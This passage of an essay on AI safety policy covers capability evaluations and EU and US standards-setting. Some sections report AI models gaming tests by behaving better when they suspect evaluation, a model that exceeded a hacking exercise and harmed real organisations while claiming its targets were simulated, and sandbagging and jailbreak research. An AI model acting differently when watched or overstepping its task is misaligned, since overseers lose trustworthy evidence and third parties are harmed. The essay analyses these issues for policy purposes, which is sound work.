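| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding | Published framework, reports on models and incidents | No, but developers must address standards |
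| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Apparently not |
| SB 315, from January 2027 | Binding | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | Apparently not |

Lawmakers have mostly avoided standardizing these tests too early, but this means each company still picks the tests others will use to judge it. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework is weak.

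### Why officials like these tests

A capability evaluation gives officials a result, a date and a threshold, so a minister can ask whether a model passed and, if it failed, what the company did. A paper on how neural networks form goals may matter more in the long run, but a minister can seldom use it to decide what to do that week. When the British institute, usually known as AISI, published its first report on trends in AI, the UK government said the report gave decision makers "the clearest data yet" on what the most advanced systems can do. By then AISI had tested more than 30 of these systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

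This preference favours research on misuse, because loss of control is much harder to test for. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests.

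Company policy has also emphasized misuse. By October 2025, Anthropic's framework had come into force mainly for risks from people misusing models, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The tests may not have caused this emphasis. Models became useful to would-be criminals before they could cause much trouble on their own, so a sensible company might have dealt with misuse first anyway.

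Officials' preference for measurable risks did not steer the whole field away from studying deception and the inner workings of models. Interpretability research grew nearly as fast as safety research in general, while very few conference papers dealt with dangerous capabilities. Governments also paid for some research on risks that are hard to measure. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and in May 2026 it examined how AI systems might become harder to oversee.

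Every signatory to the European code must assess the risk of loss of control. In California, developers may have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Attention seems to have shifted strongly towards misuse in decisions about safeguards and in the early work of government institutes, but only weakly in universities.

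The tests have created some of the demand for research on deception, because once a score can delay a product, it matters a great deal whether a model can lower that score on purpose. Researchers also use interpretability to look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test.

### When a model recognises the test

AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on it, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

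An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, and a capability evaluation tests what it can do. A model that is aware of being tested might behave unusually well in an alignment evaluation and perform unusually badly in a capability evaluation. The 96 percent figure is direct evidence only about alignment evaluations. Also, a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may behave no differently.

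Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2 went further and looked for cases in which the model's awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema complains that the company gave little idea of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

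A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

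These numbers can illustrate the problem. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and r₀ its rate when it does not. The testers will observe

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

If a is 96 percent, r₁ is 7 percent and r₀ is 34 percent, the measured rate will be about 8 percent, even though the model misbehaves four times as often elsewhere. If r₁ and r₀ are equal, awareness does not distort the measured rate, however common it is. It is therefore more useful to measure the difference between r₁ and r₀ than to count how often a model mentions being tested.

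A model can also misjudge what is part of a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The exercise was designed to measure hacking ability, but it also revealed an alignment failure.

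Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that nothing around it is real. This is sensible, because otherwise evaluators would excuse bad behaviour on the basis of a model's poor reasoning.

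If tests before release are less reliable, developers have to depend more on monitoring models in use, which is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

An evaluation also cannot show whether the safeguard it led to is switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months after it introduced the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of these conversations at 133 million. The lapse was in ordinary operations, since the company already had a threshold, a test and a safeguard.

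### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the report containing that disclosure, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives separate arguments for why such harm is unlikely, though the company acknowledges in it that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

In October METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would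 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Capability tests matter more when a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, since somebody has to keep showing that it can't. But in June, METR's hardest software tasks were already not enough to find the limits of Mythos 5. The argument that a model is too weak to do much harm also stops holding as models improve, whereas a good argument that it is aligned might still hold.

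The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change during its checks.

METR had much more access for a study, published in November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers have to trust its judgement, much as they do with the American institute's confidential tests. Cotra argues that the enthusiasm for auditors is premature because companies do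 not yet make claims about risk that are clear enough for an outsider to verify.

### What the tests have been good for

Defenders of capability evaluations can point to decisions that would have been hard to justify without such tests. The clearest case is Anthropic's introduction of filters in May 2025. The company acted on an inconclusive test result, which is appropriate when a test allows for error. It might have introduced filters eventually anyway, but the framework gave it a reason to do so before anyone had misused the model.

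Testing of safeguards has probably made them stronger, because a developer that learns exactly how a skilled attacker got past them knows what to fix. The UK government reports that the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Companies deserve much of the credit for the stronger defences, and every system AISI tested still had some weakness. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that ministries and other governments widely took up the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos models.

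Demand from companies and governments also improved the testing methods. AISI made its testing software, Inspect, free, and in June 2026 it released more of its evaluation tools. University groups can now run tests that would once have required their own engineering team. After the July incident, AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. It also checks its results for cheating and treats the counts as minimums because its detector may miss some cases.

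Outside review has also developed quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, as practice for duties it might later have, and METR reviewed it. In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a report on a newer model (METR, 2026), and by November METR was examining large amounts of the company's private data. Anthropic agreed to all of this voluntarily and could stop. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which gives researchers about a year to work out what an auditor should test.

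## Writing AI standards while the methods are unsettled

Auditors in Illinois will need agreed ways to judge what a company tells them. The European Union has already run into this problem, because its AI Act relies on technical standards that nobody had written when it became law in 2024. These standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, helps the police or controls a power grid. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other things, but does not specify how accurate they must be or how to measure accuracy.

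### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a product that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the law. This presumption begins when the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, who must show that the product breaks the law. Companies may ignore the standards and interpret the Act for themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but without the presumption. Following the code of practice for general-purpose models does not give them the presumption either.

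Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards organisations, which later vote on the drafts. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. Its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the text.

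### Why the standards ran late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The Act did not become law until the summer of 2024, so for the first year the committee was working out how to meet requirements that politicians were still negotiating. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the Commission was amending its request partly to settle the definition of "risk".

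The committee could not simply adopt international standards. One already existed for managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. The dozens of countries involved were also slow to agree. The draft on quality management, which sets out how a company should organise and document its work, received 1,288 comments and failed its first vote in January 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

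Other drafts had not reached that stage. Public consultation on CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, was due to start on 12 February 2025, according to its catalogue entry, but it started on 28 May 2026, over 15 months late. Consultation on CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, was more than eight months late.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in consultation, the committee could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The Orange Book's drafters also stopped correcting faults to avoid delaying its adoption, but CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version of their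 standards immediately.

The failed vote did not delay the quality management standard for long. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. That was about a year after public consultation began. If a later correction takes as long, companies will have released several new generations of models before it takes effect.

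### The Digital Omnibus

Companies would have had to obey the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 without most of the standards meant to explain them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to reduce the burden of digital rules on business. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes how the original proposal tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards. The final version sets fixed dates instead.

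| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the Act. Late standards were therefore only part of the problem, and they also gave governments and companies that wanted lighter rules anyway a good argument for them.

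Fixed dates are probably the better choice. If the law had waited for the standards, companies with experts on the committee could have postponed their own obligations by objecting to drafts. But companies may still have to comply in December 2027 without finished standards. The regulation directs the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are ready in time, but the Commission cannot write the standards itself.

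The regulation also creates more work for the standards bodies, because the Commission must now ask them for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws at the same time. These documents should save manufacturers from duplicating tests, but they have to build on AI standards that are mostly unfinished.

### What the draft on risk management asks for

The draft that went out for consultation in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is based on the way manufacturers manage the safety of ordinary products, and takes some of its definitions from standards for medical devices. A company has to:

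- identify how its system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse;
- estimate the probability and severity of each harm;
- compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set beforehand;
- reduce the risk where necessary, judge what remains, and keep watching after the product is on sale.

The European draft requires the company's criteria to be objective but does not say how much risk is acceptable. Appendix K and the reactor rule it belonged to fixed both a temperature limit and the equations for checking it. The draft lets companies set the limit and choose much of the method, so it is less likely to keep them using an outdated technique. But two companies selling similar products could set very different limits and both follow the standard.

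The whole procedure depends on estimating probabilities, which is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose a company tests recruitment software on n applications and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives, roughly,

n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that errors affect fewer than one applicant in 10,000. With 1,000 clean tests, it can only say that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent, which could still mean 3,000 wronged applicants per million. Both estimates assume that the test applications resemble the ones the software will receive. If an employer in another country uses the software, or people start writing their CVs differently, the estimates could become useless.

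Some harms cannot sensibly be tested by sampling. Nobody can run 30,000 independent trials of a rare failure in a national power grid, and experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of an advanced AI system. Harm to rights also has no natural unit. A company can count how often its software wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, but the count does not measure how severe each rejection is or establish how many would be acceptable. An annex to the draft offers considerations for these judgements, but the company still has to make them.

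The definition of "state of the art" limits how quickly new research will affect these judgements. The draft tells companies to take account of generally accepted good practice, and adds that this "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research". Companies therefore don't have to adopt the method in every promising paper, but they can also keep using a method that specialists have recently shown to be weak until the rest of the profession accepts the finding.

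### Why robustness is hard to standardize

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. Before measuring robustness, a tester must decide which aspects of performance should stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and where people will use it. A program that reads X-rays may read blurred images well but fail on images from a different make of scanner. A single robustness score would hide this difference, so a general standard needs to help companies choose tests that suit their product.

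Deliberate attacks are harder still. As with agent hijacking, a tester who tries too few attacks will make a system look safer than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences for image classifiers, all accepted at the same leading conference, and bypassed six completely and a seventh partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them over 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

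If a standard had listed the best attacks known in early 2018, products that defended against those attacks could have passed and been presumed robust. A standard could instead require testers to design attacks for each product. This measures security better, but the result depends on the testers' skill, so two laboratories may disagree about the same product.

The European committee has had trouble settling its text. In February 2026 it was about to send the Commission a single draft covering both robustness and accuracy. In August robustness became a separate project, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the website of DIN, Germany's standards body. The committee may only have been reorganising its documents, but a project that began in August is very unlikely to produce a finished standard by the end of the year.

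Meanwhile, companies have to prepare using provisional advice. The Spanish AI agency, AESIA, has written a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standard is ready. The guide emphasises the earlier shared draft, which may no longer cover robustness. A draft can therefore influence practice before anyone has approved it, and may continue to do so after the committee has changed its mind.

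### The American approach

NIST reduces the harm from early mistakes. Its AI guidance is voluntary, and it usually publishes drafts for comment long before they are finished. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", rough first versions of standards on subjects such as testing and documentation. NIST revises them after public comment and then offers them to standards bodies as a starting point.

In February 2026 NIST's CAISI announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different developers work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. Companies are already building agents that act for customers, so they need a common way to establish this soon. But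 if the first protocol turns out to be insecure, each company that adopts it will make it harder to replace, even though no law requires its use.

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight later. If a NIST document becomes a national or international standard, it would fall under the disclosure duty in California's SB 53. NIST's work is also read in Europe, where ETUC recommended the agency's 2024 guidance on generative AI to people following JTC 21.

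The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, to which the British and American institutes belong, works at an earlier stage. In 2026 it published a list of practices its members agree on for automated evaluations, in which software gives a model tasks and scores the answers. It also listed open questions. This format is useful in an unsettled field because a regulator can adopt the agreed practices without assuming that the open questions are settled.

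Agreement on how to run an automated test makes results from different laboratories easier to compare and repeat. But two institutes that follow the same procedure and get the same scores could still both be wrong about the risk, because the tasks may not represent a real danger, the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or the model may behave differently outside the test.

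### Who gains from an early standard

Consumer groups have good reasons to want standards soon. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, argues that the quality management standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes, as reported in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Without a standard, a careless company can decide for itself what counts as adequate management, and an inspector has nothing to compare it with. Even an imperfect common definition of risk is useful, because it lets engineers, lawyers and regulators argue about the same thing.

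A standard also creates a market for testing. The catalogue page for the unfinished logging standard already carries sponsored listings for three large certification companies. A laboratory has little reason to hire specialists and buy equipment until it knows what customers will need tested, and after it invests in one method, it has a reason to oppose changing it.

Large technology companies can influence the text of standards more easily than others can. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google deeply involved in European AI standards. The group accused them of promoting permissive rules and described independent experts as outnumbered and short of money. Its investigation drew on public documents, social media and interviews with just over ten people, so it is better evidence of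 who took part than of what each company achieved. But company engineers know how the systems work, and a committee without them could easily ask for something impossible.

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports on interviews with 23 European organisations about the coming standards, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and pays particular attention to small firms. A start-up may be unable to send an engineer to years of committee meetings or to pay for the compliance work afterwards, while a large company can do both. If compliance costs €200,000, that is 10 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. The Omnibus reduces this disadvantage by offering small companies simpler documentation and quality management, but it does not give them more influence over the standards.

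Outsiders also have trouble seeing who wanted what. A complaint to the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, objected that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or list of members. In a letter published by the European Ombudsman, Anjinho called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies were more open (the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). A researcher who knows that a proposed measure is flawed may not hear of it until the consultation, when the committee is in a hurry to finish. Even then, the researcher may have to pay to read the text. Germany's standards body sells the risk management draft from €173.40, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

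### What to fix first

The risks of an early standard depend on what it specifies. The table sorts some of the European and international projects by their main type of content, although several combine more than one type.

| Kind of standard | Examples | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Quality management; risk management | Companies do needless paperwork, and buyers may trust a badly tested product |
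| Reporting | Logging; information for users | Companies keep some useless records and miss some useful ones |
| Measurement | Metrics for data quality; statistical tests of robustness | Companies improve the score without making the product safer |

Reporting requirements are usually the safest standards to set first. Suppose every developer has to record which version of a system it tested, how many attempts it made, what tools the system had and how often the system failed. If researchers later find a better way to analyse the results, much of the old data will still be useful. They can even use the logs to discover that a measure was bad. Logs have drawbacks, particularly for privacy, and a developer cannot go back and record something it left out.

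Process standards need more caution, because people easily confuse good management with a good product. The quality management standard EN 18286 mainly offers a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". A company could follow the standard carefully, fully document a poor test and still sell a system that discriminates. But its records would help an inspector find out why, and the company could replace the test without redesigning its management processes.

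Measurement standards are the riskiest kind to set early, especially when they include a pass mark. If meeting a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, companies have a strong reason to optimise whatever it measures, and the presumption remains until somebody changes the standard or proves that a product breaks the law. Companies may also resist a better test if products they already sell would fail it. The risk is greatest when testing resistance to deliberate attacks or testing models that can recognise tests, because good scores may be poor evidence of how a system behaves in use. The risk is much smaller when the standard measures a stable physical quantity, such as how long a system takes to switch off.

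Regulators cannot avoid measurement, because risk management depends on having some numbers. A reasonable compromise is to standardize how companies report measurements before deciding which results are good enough. Companies would state their test conditions, uncertainty and known weaknesses in a common form, and regulators could require particular tests where the evidence for them was already strong. This would leave some weak products on the market for longer, so it is better suited to harms that regulators can detect and correct after release than to irreversible ones.

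### Effects on research

It is still unclear whether the new standards have changed what researchers study, because counts of AI safety papers do not show which work a standard prompted. Research on attacking and defending language models was growing quickly before the first AI Act standard appeared in July 2026, so published standards cannot have started that growth. Drafts and the Act itself may have had some influence earlier, particularly on researchers who sat on the committee.

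ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee put other proposals for AI standards on hold until public consultation ended on the ones the Commission had requested. The legal deadline therefore displaced some work that experts wanted to do, at least for a time.

Public money also pays experts to take part. StandICT, an EU-backed programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 specialists in digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average, according to the European Commission. That might cover travel and a few weeks' work, but it would not pay for a serious study of whether a proposed measure tracks real harm. Unless a research funder pays for such studies, the committee must rely on work that companies and universities chose to do for other reasons.

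Standards can also affect how specialists are trained. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a standard that JTC 21 published in 2026 on the skills a professional AI ethicist should have. If employers start to ask for those skills, universities will probably teach them, and the committee's view of the subject could then influence which questions new specialists think to ask.
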